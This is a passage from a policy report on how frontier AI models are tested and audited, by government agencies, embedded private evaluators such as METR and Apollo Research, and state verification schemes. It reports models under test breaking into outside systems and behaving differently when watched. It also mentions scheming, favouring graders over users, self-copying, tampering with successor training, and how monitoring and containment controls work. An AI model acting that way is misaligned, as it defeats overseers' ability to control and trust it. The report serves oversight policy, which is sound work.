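A merger would also shift the work towards hacking, since the NSA is not the government's expert on pathogens or nerve agents. It would put more secrets in one place, and the Congressional Research Service warns that concentrating sensitive details of models and data on cyber threats in federal systems could attract attackers.

On balance, the case for separation is stronger, because most of the duplication can be avoided more simply. CAISI is already supposed to be the industry's main contact in government. It could receive each model once and arrange, through the interagency taskforce it convenes, for NSA staff to run their secret tests on it. Each agency would keep its own methods and reach its own judgement.

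### Guidance for people who run tests

A test result is useful to others only if they know how the tester got it. NIST has been working through testing methods one at a time. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, an early NIST draft open for comment until 31 March 2026, deals with tests that a computer can run and score by itself. NIST acknowledged in the draft that consistent practices for making evaluations valid, transparent and reproducible were "only beginning to emerge". Another NIST publication, AI 800-3, argues that evaluators should state the statistical model behind their analysis, so that readers can see which conclusions a score supports.

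The newest draft, SP 2400-801, is on measuring uplift. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) invited comments on it from 24 November. In the simplest experiment, researchers divide people at random into two groups, give both the same task and let only one group use the model:

uplift = success rate with the model − success rate without it

Uplift, the difference in success rates between people with and without AI, is easy to calculate but hard to measure reliably. In a 2025 laboratory trial by the research group Active Site, 153 novices tried biology tasks of the kind needed to recover a virus from its genetic material. About 5.2% of those with AI models completed the core set of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those who had only the internet. The measured uplift was therefore −1.4 percentage points, but this does not prove that the models were harmless.

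Those percentages represent only four successes in one group and five in the other, so a rough 95% confidence interval for the uplift is wide, from about −9 to +6 percentage points. The result is consistent with no help at all and with help that nearly doubled a novice's chance of success. A larger trial, or one that also counted partial progress, could better distinguish these possibilities, but a laboratory trial with hundreds of people takes months and a lot of money.

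The result also goes out of date. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed transcripts of the participants' conversations with the models and found that the models had often given wrong advice. This suggests that bad advice contributed to the novices' failure, along with the cause many people had assumed, a lack of tacit knowledge (the feel for the work that comes only with practice). In one example, a model from mid-2025 recommended the wrong DNA fragments and the wrong way to assemble them, while a 2026 model got both right. Failures caused by bad advice go away as the advice improves, so officials who relied on the original trial to judge a 2026 model could badly underestimate it.

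Government is well placed to write guidance on how to test AI models. Each developer would prefer a method that makes its own models look safe, and a private evaluator might favour one that only it can sell. NIST does not develop commercial AI models and has long worked with industry on measurement standards. It cannot make anyone follow its guidance, though, and if a method takes a year to agree on, developers may have released two or three generations of models by then.

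The government responded faster to accidents during testing. On 16 October 2026, about ten weeks after the first public reports of break-ins by models under test, CAISSI, the NSA and the cyber defence agency CISA released ten voluntary practices. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) is mainly for organisations that train or evaluate agents that work for long periods with little supervision. gHale (2026), in *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents*, adds that unreleased models and models with reduced safeguards are a particular concern. Developers lend these versions to government testers, so the advice also applies to the agencies' own laboratories.

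The document introduces the term "control incident" for when an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take and that break the operator's explicit or implicit limits, whether or not an outsider is affected. An attacker hijacking the agent doesn't count, because the agent was following someone's instructions. A near-miss is an event that could foreseeably have become an incident. Counting near-misses matters because there will probably be many more of them than break-ins, and each can expose a weak control before the weakness leads to damage.

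The ten practices cover incident preparation, detection, response, recovery and reporting. Much of the preparation is ordinary computer security applied to AI agents. An agent should have access only to what its task requires. It should be able to reach only approved network addresses, through a monitored gateway, and operators should block any route it could use to copy a model's weights. They should also assume that agents will "frequently locate and exploit" mistakes in the setup.

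Anthropic's summer break-ins depended on an unintended internet connection. An approved list would have blocked attempts to reach a real company, whatever the models believed about their surroundings. Someone could have misconfigured the list too, so the document also recommends testing the controls before use and having a quick way to shut an agent down.

After an incident, companies should coordinate with those affected, notify the government and share information publicly. Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, argues that the NIST guidance leaves victims dangerously exposed. The criticism has some merit. The guidance does tell developers to work with affected parties and set up a channel for outsiders to report incidents. But it is written for organisations whose agents escape their control, and a small firm that finds an intruder in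 its network may not know whose agent it is or whom to contact.

The agencies intend to do more. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) summarises a May meeting of more than 400 people and lists clearer responsibilities for developers, deployers and users among the areas for future work. NIST also plans to update SP 800-61, its general guide to handling cybersecurity incidents, which the victim of an incident would be more likely to consult than a guide written for AI laboratories.

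### The cryptographic weaknesses of December 2026

On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement that each had separately discovered mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. Both had told the US government before telling the public. They did not name the algorithms or reveal their methods, and they said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public.

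By then agencies had begun to act. On 2 December the NSA urged operators of the most sensitive American networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography, newer methods designed to withstand quantum computers. The companies said that the weaknesses do not affect the new US post-quantum standards. The Record reported that the Americans had briefed Britain's cybersecurity agency, which confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms now in use. The British agency also saw no immediate threat. Anthropic and OpenAI brought their own switch forward to the first half of 2027.

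Such a discovery is harder to handle than an ordinary software flaw. Researchers who find a security flaw in a browser can tell its maker privately, wait for a patch and then publish. But an encryption algorithm has no single maker, and banks, phone companies, armies and hospitals have built it into millions of products. Replacing it can take years. Users have no reason to hurry unless the discoverers explain the weakness, but attackers may then exploit it before most users have switched.

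Only a government could coordinate all of the response. It could ask mathematicians with security clearances to check the claim without publishing it, brief an allied government in secret, and press the operators of classified networks to change their systems. Its confirmation also gave outsiders reason to believe a warning when they could not see the evidence. Two AI companies asking them to change their encryption on trust would have been much less convincing. Government coordination is less necessary on the commercial internet, where a few browser makers and cloud companies could agree among themselves to replace much of the cryptography.

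This example supports reporting dangerous discoveries to the government more than it supports having the government do the testing. The companies found the weaknesses in their own tests and disclosed them directly. There is no public evidence that a CAISI evaluation, the NSA's benchmark or the framework under Executive Order 14409 uncovered the weaknesses or was used to pass on the warning. The companies did not need a testing agreement to contact the government, although officials who had worked with them for two years may have found the warning easier to understand.

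The episode is also some evidence against the suspicion that the NSA would rather exploit a weakness than fix it. The agency intercepts communications and could benefit from broken encryption, yet within days it publicly told operators of the most sensitive networks to hurry. But secrecy was unattractive in this case, because two competing companies had found weaknesses independently and were about to disclose them publicly, and a foreign laboratory might soon have done the same.

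## The case for independent private evaluators and auditors

Private evaluators have specialised in testing whether a model deceives its developer and whether a company's own safety controls work. Government testers know more than anyone else about weapons and codebreaking, but they have no comparable lead in these areas. Since October 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI have agreed to let some private evaluators work on site.

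### What private testers can do well

AI evaluation has become so specialised that a scientist from a weapons programme would have no head start on some of its problems. Apollo Research, for example, has worked with OpenAI on training methods meant to prevent scheming, in which a model secretly pursues aims its developer did not intend. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) reports that their joint research also found that models behave differently when they are aware of being tested or watched, and that they can increasingly favour what the grader seems to want over what the user asked for as reinforcement learning goes on.

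Private evaluators can also examine the company around the model. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why testing a finished model shortly before release is not enough:

- Some of the worst dangers may arise while the company is using the model internally. A misaligned model might start running copies of itself without permission, or tamper with the training of its successor.
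- Many risks depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of a model and how staff respond to an alarm.
- A model that realises it is in a test may behave better than it would elsewhere.

Government testers could look into all of this too, and in 2025 they saw some of OpenAI's and Anthropic's training data and classifiers. But a company has reasons to be warier of officials, because the administration has already made Anthropic suspend access to one model, and federal agencies can switch to a competitor. A private evaluator can do neither, so a company risks less by letting it read internal documents and talk to engineers. But the company can also ignore a private evaluator more easily.

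Private organisations can move fast because they don't have to follow the government's rules on hiring and contracts. Anthropic announced that a team from METR had started work 16 days after it signed the White House accord. The two had already worked together for a year, which helped. Careful reviews still take time. METR published its review of part of Anthropic's August risk report on 5 November, almost four months after the date of the models it covered.

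That review is also the best example of a private evaluator's freedom to publish. Anthropic had argued that its models posed little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk from the models of 15 July was low, but called it "plausible that they had crossed their early warning threshold at the time." Few companies would choose to publicise that about themselves. By contrast, the government's original agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for making the test results public.

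Private evaluators may also be more independent of politics, though this is harder to measure. The government's testing centre has had three names in three years, and one change of name came with a narrower list of risks to study. Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that, on the day of the accord, President Trump promised never to "stifle the growth" of the technology and the vice president praised working with AI companies over regulating them. Officials in such an administration might hesitate to publish an alarming result about an American model. They might also not be believed. Many of the president's supporters regard Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as an enemy, so a harsh government report on Claude might look like revenge even if its tests were sound. A nonprofit doesn't have that problem, although it may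 have others, including friendships and funders in the industry.

### The accord's four layers

The main public commitment to private auditing is the White House accord of 29 September 2026. It fits on one page, plus another for the signatures. As Mascellino summarises it, companies that train and deploy frontier models should set up four layers of controls and audits:

1. **Internal controls.** The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including risks involving hacking, biology and chemistry, and stops the models from getting into computer systems in unintended ways.
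2. **An internal checking team.** A separate team makes sure that the controls, monitoring and detection work as intended and that someone fixes any problems.
3. **An independent external auditor or evaluator.** An outsider assesses whether the controls are working.
4. **A board committee.** An independent committee of the company's directors gets reports from the people who run the controls and from both sets of auditors, and makes sure that problems are fixed.

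Banks and other large companies have long organised their financial controls in a similar way. Suppose an AI company has a rule that no model under test may reach the open internet. The first layer is software that blocks outside connections and records every attempt. The internal team tries a forbidden connection to check that the block holds and the alarm goes off. The external auditor picks 50 past tests at random, compares their settings with the rule and finds that three had no block at all. The board committee reads the report and asks why the internal team missed all three, who will fix them and by when.

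The third layer is useful here because the internal team may have tested only the setups it knew about. An outsider who samples real tests may find an error like the stray connection behind Anthropic's summer break-ins, but could also miss it. If three of 1,000 tests were set up incorrectly, an auditor who checked 50 at random would miss all three about 86% of the time.

### What the accord leaves open

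The accord sets no qualifications for auditors, so a company could hire an experienced financial auditing firm with no background in AI, or a research group that knows AI models well but has never audited a company. The word "evaluator" in the third layer could also allow a company to use someone who only tests the model, and a model's test score reveals little about whether the controls around it work.

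Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, sees a "giant loophole" in the deal and asks who audits the AI auditors. Avani Desai runs a cybersecurity assessment firm that sells accredited AI assurance services, so she would benefit from a rule that favoured accredited firms. Her question is still fair, and official approval of auditors is one possible answer.

The accord also does not specify who pays the auditor. Unless the two agree otherwise, a company will probably pay its own auditor, as listed companies do for their financial audits. The accord has no rule on publishing the auditor's report. The board committee must receive it, but customers, officials and the public have no right to see it. An auditor could find that a company's monitoring had been switched off for a month and tell only the board.

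The pact also lacks more technical rules, such as how often an auditor must return, what it may examine, and whether a company must tell anyone if it dismisses an auditor before the work is finished. Financial auditing has developed detailed rules on these questions over many decades. It would be unreasonable to expect them all in a one-page pact signed by the president and six executives, but without them two companies could do very different things and both claim to have met the third layer.

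### From the signing to the first deadlines

On the day of the signing, Trump said he would name someone within days to oversee the accord. He also suggested that a committee of about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). In practice, the job has gone to a White House task force called the Super Intelligence Force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence.

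The task force had formally adopted its charter by 15 October (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*). It started with a 120-day deadline and told AI companies to report incidents, warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

The accord had no dates of its own. Officials and the six companies agreed on some at a meeting on 3 December, and the White House published them that evening. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

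| What each company should have | By when |
|---|---|
| Its own staff team watching over model safety | End of December 2026 |
| A contract with an outside auditor | End of December 2026 |
| A public plan, with dates, for its technical safety controls | End of December 2026 |
| Its own minimum standards for those controls | End of January 2027 |
| A first compliance review by independent directors (an aim) | End of January 2027 |

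The order of the dates is a little odd, because each company has to hire its auditor a month before it needs minimum standards for the controls. An auditor that starts in early January may therefore have no firm standards to audit against. That could be useful if the auditor helps to spot weak standards before the company adopts them. It would be a problem if the auditor helped to write the standards and then judged how well its own advice worked. Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

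Under the accord, the outsider assesses whether the company's controls work. In the White House statement, which The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes from a Reuters report, the companies instead hire an external auditor "to monitor model safety". An auditor could do that by regularly testing the models without ever looking at the controls. The statement is probably just loosely worded, but a company that wanted a light audit could cite it. The promise about the board is the weakest of the five, because the companies only "will aim to" hold the meeting.

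The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices for AI safety. The December meeting produced a timetable but no common standard. Each company sets its own minimum standards, which are due in January, so the six companies' minimums could all differ.

Anthropic and OpenAI had already announced outside evaluators by then, and both linked their announcements to the accord.

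### METR's team at Anthropic

Anthropic's arrangement began with a September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, in which Amodei went further than the accord and committed the company to giving outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". They would check whether Anthropic kept to its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess the alignment of its training processes as well as its finished models. Amodei compared them with the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks.

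Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had started. The terms are broad:

- **Access.** Six METR staff work in Anthropic's offices with access similar to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) adds that Anthropic gave them company equipment, workspace and the use of internal tools.
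- **Scope.** METR assesses risk across the company's models and safety practices, which builds on its earlier reviews of Anthropic's risk reports.
- **Publication.** METR will publish its results, and Anthropic cannot veto them, a point that Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, put in his headline.
- **Redaction.** Anthropic can require narrow redactions of sensitive information.

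Anthropic says it wants to be accountable to the public, but some of the evidence about its models would help attackers, and some, such as figures on computing and training, would help competitors. Under this arrangement, a trusted outsider can read that evidence and publish a reasoned conclusion without releasing the evidence. Readers then have to trust the outsider, so they need to be able to tell when something is missing. In the November review, METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had used its redaction rights and whether any findings depended significantly on the redacted material. METR described all the redactions that were important to its conclusions.

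Anthropic also works with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture, and it is in early talks with several other organisations, including Hugging Face. These other evaluators have less access than METR and more limited rights to publish. An audit of an AI company requires both experience in checking a client's procedures, which large consulting firms like Accenture have, and knowledge of models, which METR has more of.

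Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check. Besides METR's social ties to the industry, Gyges objects that it has too few staff and that Anthropic can take away whatever authority METR has over it. Amodei's comparison with bank supervision is weak on this last point, because a bank cannot remove a supervisor who has a legal right to be there, whereas METR's team is at Anthropic by invitation.

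Gyges wrote a month before the arrangement started, and its published terms address part of the criticism. If Anthropic ended METR's access after a bad report, METR could presumably say so publicly, and the company would face pressure to explain why. That gives Anthropic a reason to keep the team, but a company with something very damaging to hide might still prefer a week of bad headlines. Six people will also miss things in a company of that size, even if nobody hides anything. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's head of policy, told TechCrunch that access is not enough unless evaluators also have the expertise and use tests that others can repeat, according to EconoTimes.

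In an older post, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR said it had not meant to claim that it had audited anything or was providing meaningful oversight. Its work at Anthropic is much closer to an audit than anything it did then.

### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, responded to Amodei's pledge on 12 September by promising that OpenAI would do the same. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named four organisations. Unlike METR's team at Anthropic, each has a defined question and gets the access OpenAI considers necessary to answer it. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the terms for three of them at length, and Transluce sets out its own terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

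| Assessor | What it examines | What it can see |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developer, and whether OpenAI would notice | At first, selected released and unreleased models, training data, test results and monitoring records |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training, to help find and fix faults | Model internals, which it analyses with its own platform |
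| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | Versions of the model from that run, records of its attempts at tasks, and monitoring records |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own alignment tests catch deception, manipulation and cheating | A handful of models, selected internal tests, and many records of past training and testing |

Apollo has a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months. It will check four claims: that training did not give models a reason to subvert their developer, that strong tests do not get them to try, that they have not tried during internal use, and that their reasoning would reveal any attempt. The claims support one another. For example, finding no subversion in the tests is more reassuring when there is good reason to think a model could not hide its reasoning.

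METR sets its own priorities within its chosen training run. In an earlier review for OpenAI, in October 2026, METR found gaps in the company's internal monitoring, and OpenAI then acted on them. The two have provisionally agreed on another test of the monitoring.

Goodfire's role is different because its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use them to improve their models, although it will also publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz says this "seems a lot like" contract work, and he may well be right. The work could still make the models safer, but it would not tell outsiders much about whether OpenAI's safety claims are true.

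The assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. Under Apollo's terms, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, even if it supports a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from interviews with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal and how it limits the conclusions.

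Apollo Research calls these "meta-transparency" rights. They are a clever compromise, because readers learn how much to rely on a report even when they can't see everything behind it. But the rule on interviews could keep out important findings when an interview is the only evidence. If an engineer told Apollo that managers had ignored a warning, and no document supported this, Apollo could print it only if the company confirmed it, which the company would have little reason to do.

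Transluce is the most open about the conditions of its access. For six weeks from early December, its staff can use at least one unreleased OpenAI model and read raw chains of thought, the unedited reasoning a model writes before it answers. They can also bring some of their own tests and tools. OpenAI approves the staff in advance, after screening them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest, and decides on any request for more access. Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI covers the computing, equipment and workspace.

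Disputes go first to a contact at OpenAI, then to its executives and the OpenAI Foundation board's Safety and Security Committee. Transluce can also go to the committee directly. In its final report, Transluce will list what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected the findings. It will describe its working conditions using AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum.

The most serious restriction is that Transluce cannot publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only in-house. Suppose it found that such a model had lied about its work and that OpenAI's tests had missed it. The committee would get the full report, but the public version would have to leave the result out. Private testers' best argument against checks done just before release is that they can examine models much earlier, but under this restriction they can report what they find in internal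 models only to the company's overseers.

NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive than the "employee level" access Altman had promised. Transluce agrees that its access is "not comparable". Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors, because OpenAI admitted them voluntarily, but argues that the programme falls well short of Altman's promise. OpenAI presented the programme as meeting its commitments under the accord, and Mowshowitz thinks this is plausible. If both are right, the accord's commitments are much weaker than what either chief executive promised in September.

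OpenAI and Transluce intend to follow the pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027, with broader and deeper access, but they have not finished working out the details. Starting narrowly also has some advantages, because each outsider with wide access is another way for trade secrets or model weights to leak. METR now has agreements with two competitors, and limiting assessors to defined questions makes it easier to keep one company's secrets from the other. But it also makes it easier for a company to steer assessors away from its worst problems, even unintentionally.

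### What an audit adds to a model test

Many of a developer's most important safety claims are about its conduct, which benchmarks can't measure. It might claim that it monitors every internal use of its best model, or that staff investigate alarms within a day. An auditor could compare the list of running systems with the list of monitored ones, then pick 30 alarms and see what happened to each.

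An audit also shows readers the evidence behind a claim. Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 argued that Claude Opus 4.6 could not easily automate the work of the company's entry-level researchers, and so posed very little risk of catastrophe by automating research. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* pointed out that this judgement was based mainly on an internal survey of 16 employees. Anthropic used the survey because the model had reached the top of most of its tests for independent work, so the scores could no longer distinguish it from a stronger model. A reader who knows this will be less confident in the claim, though the 16 employees may be good judges of what the model can do. METR (2026) expected Anthropic to change the public version of its report in line with the review, and said it would publish a further review if other changes affected METR's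 opinion.

"Audit" can still mean anything from a few days of reviewing documents to years of constant inspection. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit that the former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage launched in January 2026, proposed four AI assurance levels to make the differences clear. An audit at a higher level gives more confidence that the company's claims are true.

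- **Level 1** is an audit of particular systems, done in a limited time and with limited access. It is close to the outside testing that AI companies were already arranging when AVERI proposed the scale.
- **Levels 2 and 3** give auditors deeper access and look at more of the organisation, so that they depend less and less on what the company chooses to tell them.
- **Level 4** is continuous checking that would hold up even if the company was trying to deceive the auditor. It is meant to be strong enough for a treaty between countries that don't trust each other.

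A company might claim that it monitors every internal use of its best model. To check this, a level 1 auditor might read the monitoring policy, interview the person in charge and test the monitor on a few examples. With deeper access, auditors could search the company's systems for uses that the monitor misses. A level 4 auditor would have to rule out that the company was running the model on undisclosed computers, perhaps by tracking its chips and electricity use. No one has shown how to do that reliably for a large AI company.

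By this measure, Transluce's six-week pilot is probably near level 1, although it goes further than an ordinary model test by reading raw reasoning and past training records. METR's work at Anthropic seems to go beyond that, since it has no announced end and covers the company's practices. It is still far from level 4, because Anthropic runs the systems that METR inspects and could in principle hide something from it. The accord doesn't specify a level. If its signatories named the level they were buying, outsiders could easily compare the six audits, and a company that had bought the cheapest kind would find it harder to boast of having an independent audit.

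Higher levels require more money and staff time and increase the risk of leaks, so level 4 would be excessive for most companies. They would also need many more people who understand both auditing and frontier models. METR already has roles at both Anthropic and OpenAI, which suggests that developers have few evaluators to choose from. If METR overlooks a type of problem, the audits of both companies could be affected.

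### Is the accord just self-policing?

Trump told reporters that he was seeing "tremendous self-policing" and called the accord "morally binding". Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, doubted that the country should put so much faith in it and pointed to the recent hacking incidents. Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society told the AP that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks. Rugaber and colleagues noted that the companies were already taking some of the accord's steps or had promised to.

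On the day of the signing, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems, according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). If so, people inside the company foresaw trouble, but their warnings did not prevent it.

Supporters reply that the accord has others check a company's judgement. At the White House, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta said its several layers of auditing and controls would build public confidence that the technology works as intended (Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*). Under the third layer, someone from outside checks the company's work, and under the fourth, the findings go to directors who are supposed to be independent of management. An executive who dismissed a warning would then have to explain that decision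 to a board that had the outsider's report, which might well have made a difference at OpenAI.

They also argue that companies have good commercial reasons to be careful. Jensen Huang of Nvidia said, "Safety is how trust is earned." The day before the signing, OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns, though no law required it to, and Altman said the company would delay going public until it could make confident safety decisions. David Sacks, now an adviser to Trump on AI, saw the accord as companies "accepting responsibility". But Amodei, who also signed it, called it only "a start", and the accord itself states that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations" over time.

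The reply is a good answer to the claim that the accord is nothing but self-policing. METR has publicly disagreed with Anthropic about Anthropic's own models, and OpenAI acted on what METR found in its monitoring, though no law required either company to accept outside scrutiny. But both companies had invited METR in and wanted to listen, or at least to be seen listening. These cases are much weaker evidence of what would happen at a company that hired its auditor only to meet the December deadline. Nothing in the accord would stop such a company from choosing a friendly firm, giving it a narrow question and keeping the answer private.

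## Private testers working to government rules

A company that picks its own auditor can pick a lenient one, and a government that does all the testing may run short of testers. People who accept both points often want officials to set the standard and approve the testers, and other organisations to run the tests. Scale AI's partnership with the government's testing centre already divides the work similarly on a small scale.

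How well a larger version worked would depend on who appoints the tester, who pays, who sees the results and who decides what to do about them. Current proposals differ on all of these.

### Federal research centres as assessors

On 9 October 2026 the Federation of American Scientists published a proposal by Mingyan Liu to change who runs the secret hacking tests under Executive Order 14409. The NSA now helps write the tests and decides which models pass the threshold. Liu would give the testing to federally funded research and development centres, which are run by universities or nonprofits. The candidates are MITRE's National Security Engineering Center, MIT Lincoln Laboratory, Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute and a computing centre at the Institute for Defense Analyses. They already do classified work for the agencies involved.

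The Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* (2026) gives the steps:

1. The agencies named in the order write the classified benchmarks, as they do now.
2. A developer volunteers a model. The Defense Department assigns it to one of the centres, and the developer gives that centre access directly.
3. The centre tests the model on isolated computers and keeps full logs.
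4. The centre sends its sponsoring agency a classified report, which finds that the model exceeds the threshold, does not exceed it, or is "undetermined".
5. The NSA director reads the report and makes the final decision.

Liu bases the proposal on FedRAMP, the government's approval scheme for cloud services. An independent assessor reports on how well a cloud service meets federal security standards, and an official at a federal agency then decides whether to accept the remaining risk. Liu keeps those roles separate but changes who pays the assessor. Cloud companies hire their own FedRAMP assessors, whereas the Defense Department would pay the research centres, whose agreements restrict outside work. A developer therefore could not threaten to take its business elsewhere.

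Liu expects 15 to 30 evaluations a year at first, and suggests budgeting $30 million to $75 million for the first year and $20 million to $50 million a year after that. At the later budget, 15 to 30 evaluations would cost about $0.7 million to $3.3 million each. The work would need an estimated 38 to 58 staff-years a year, less than 1% of the 6,053 that Congress lets the Defense Department buy from such centres. These are rough guesses, as Liu acknowledges, because the department does not publish what each centre uses.

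Liu favours the centres over CAISI, arguing that CAISI has too little money and too few staff to test that many models within the order's 30 days, and that the order keeps authority with national security agencies. The centres have security clearances and secure buildings. One of them, the Software Engineering Institute, helped the Defense Department create its cybersecurity certification for contractors. That is good evidence that the institute can design an assessment scheme, but weaker evidence that it can test a frontier model.

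The centres would be much more independent of developers than of the government. All four work for agencies that help carry out the order, and the NSA director could overrule any of them. But the centres' findings would be in writing, so if a centre found that a model fell below the threshold and the director labelled it a covered frontier model anyway, a congressional committee with the right clearances could ask why.

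Developers would gain less, because the proposed report goes to officials. Liu argues that developers have little reason to volunteer unless they can check that the government tests every company the same way. Giving each developer a classified summary of its own result would help, at least for companies with cleared staff.

### Licensed verification organisations

An independent verification organisation (IVO) is a private body that a government approves to judge how well AI developers manage their risks. The group Fathom has promoted the idea across the country. Fathom (2026) announced in April that Virginia's governor had signed a law ordering a study of IVOs, and later reported that Connecticut's legislature had passed a bill with a voluntary pilot.

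California has gone further by enacting a law, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026. The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) names Fathom as the source of the bill. Lawmakers weakened the bill considerably before passing it. The mid-2026 version would have created a state commission to publish standards for assessing AI models, with a minimum level and a more demanding one, according to the California Assembly's analysis.

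The signed text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), does not create a commission. The state's Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to decide how auditors gain and lose IVO status. Applicants propose their own benchmarks and methods, so the state will approve the testers but may set little of the standard they test against.

Developers are not required to hire an IVO. A developer that hires one may pay it market rates, as long as the payment does not depend on the result. The IVO must report every year to the agency and the legislature on its methods and on relevant changes in its funding, but the law does not require it to report its findings on individual models. If someone sues a developer over harm from its model, the court may consider an audit done to the identified standards, but the audit does not decide the case.

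Newsom signed a companion law, AB 1405, on the same day. From 2029, only registered auditors may sell audits of compliance with the state's AI laws, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). They may not seek a job with a company while they are auditing it. An earlier version of the bill also barred them from taking a job there for 12 months after the audit. Licensed accountants can be exempt from some of the reporting and independence rules, presumably because their profession already has such rules.

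Illinois is the state that requires audits. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) reports that a law signed on 6 July requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. The law also covers the auditor's independence, experience and access to the company's materials, according to DLA Piper (2026). Most of the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audit requirement starts in a later, second phase, according to Wilson Sonsini (2026).

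Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* lists it as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. The bill would make assessment compulsory for the largest developers, but a voluntary scheme could copy its system for assessment, which is the most detailed so far.

Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a new under secretary of commerce would license the IVOs. A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to retain one. At least every six months, the IVO would send its report to the Commerce Department and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not withhold an unfavorable report. The developer would have 14 days to explain what it would fix, and the IVO would have another seven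 to judge whether those fixes were enough. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer would have to publish a summary and a redacted copy.

An IVO that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the commerce secretary within 72 hours, and the secretary could suspend the model. For lesser problems, the bill lets later regulations determine when a developer must act. Fathom, which supports the bill, wants the government to have more ways to make companies close gaps early.

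### Accreditation by NIST

NIST has approved private laboratories since 1976 through its National Voluntary Laboratory Accreditation Program, which covers fields from building materials to computer security. A laboratory applies and pays a fee, and NIST's assessors check its staff, equipment and methods against an international standard. In many fields the laboratory must also take a proficiency test, in which it measures something whose true value the organisers know.

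Accreditation applies to the laboratory, so a separate rule has to give the laboratory's test results some effect. For example, the maker of an encryption product hires an accredited laboratory to test it against a federal standard. NIST and its Canadian partner review the laboratory's report and decide whether to issue a certificate. Federal agencies that use encryption to protect sensitive information need certified products, so makers have a strong reason to take part even though no general law requires them to.

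In June, Obernolte and Trahan released a discussion draft that came close to this pattern for AI. Cybersecurity Dive reported that NIST's CAISI would have certified the IVOs and received their audits. According to a summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, CAISI would have received $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029. The FRONTIER Act moved the licensing to the new under secretary.

The proficiency test may be the most useful part to copy. NIST could train a model to hide a skill at writing malicious code, then give it to laboratories that want accreditation. The results would show NIST how well each laboratory could find the skill, without anyone having to agree on how safe a frontier model should be. NIST would need to hide something different in each round, since laboratories would soon learn what to look for.

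The table compares Liu's proposal with the two IVO schemes and with NIST's arrangement for encryption products.

| | Research centres | California's SB 813 | FRONTIER Act | NIST's encryption testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who approves testers | Defense Department | State agency | Commerce Department | NIST |
| Who picks one for a given job | Defense Department | The developer | The developer | The product's maker |
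| Who pays | Defense Department | Usually the developer | The developer | The product's maker |
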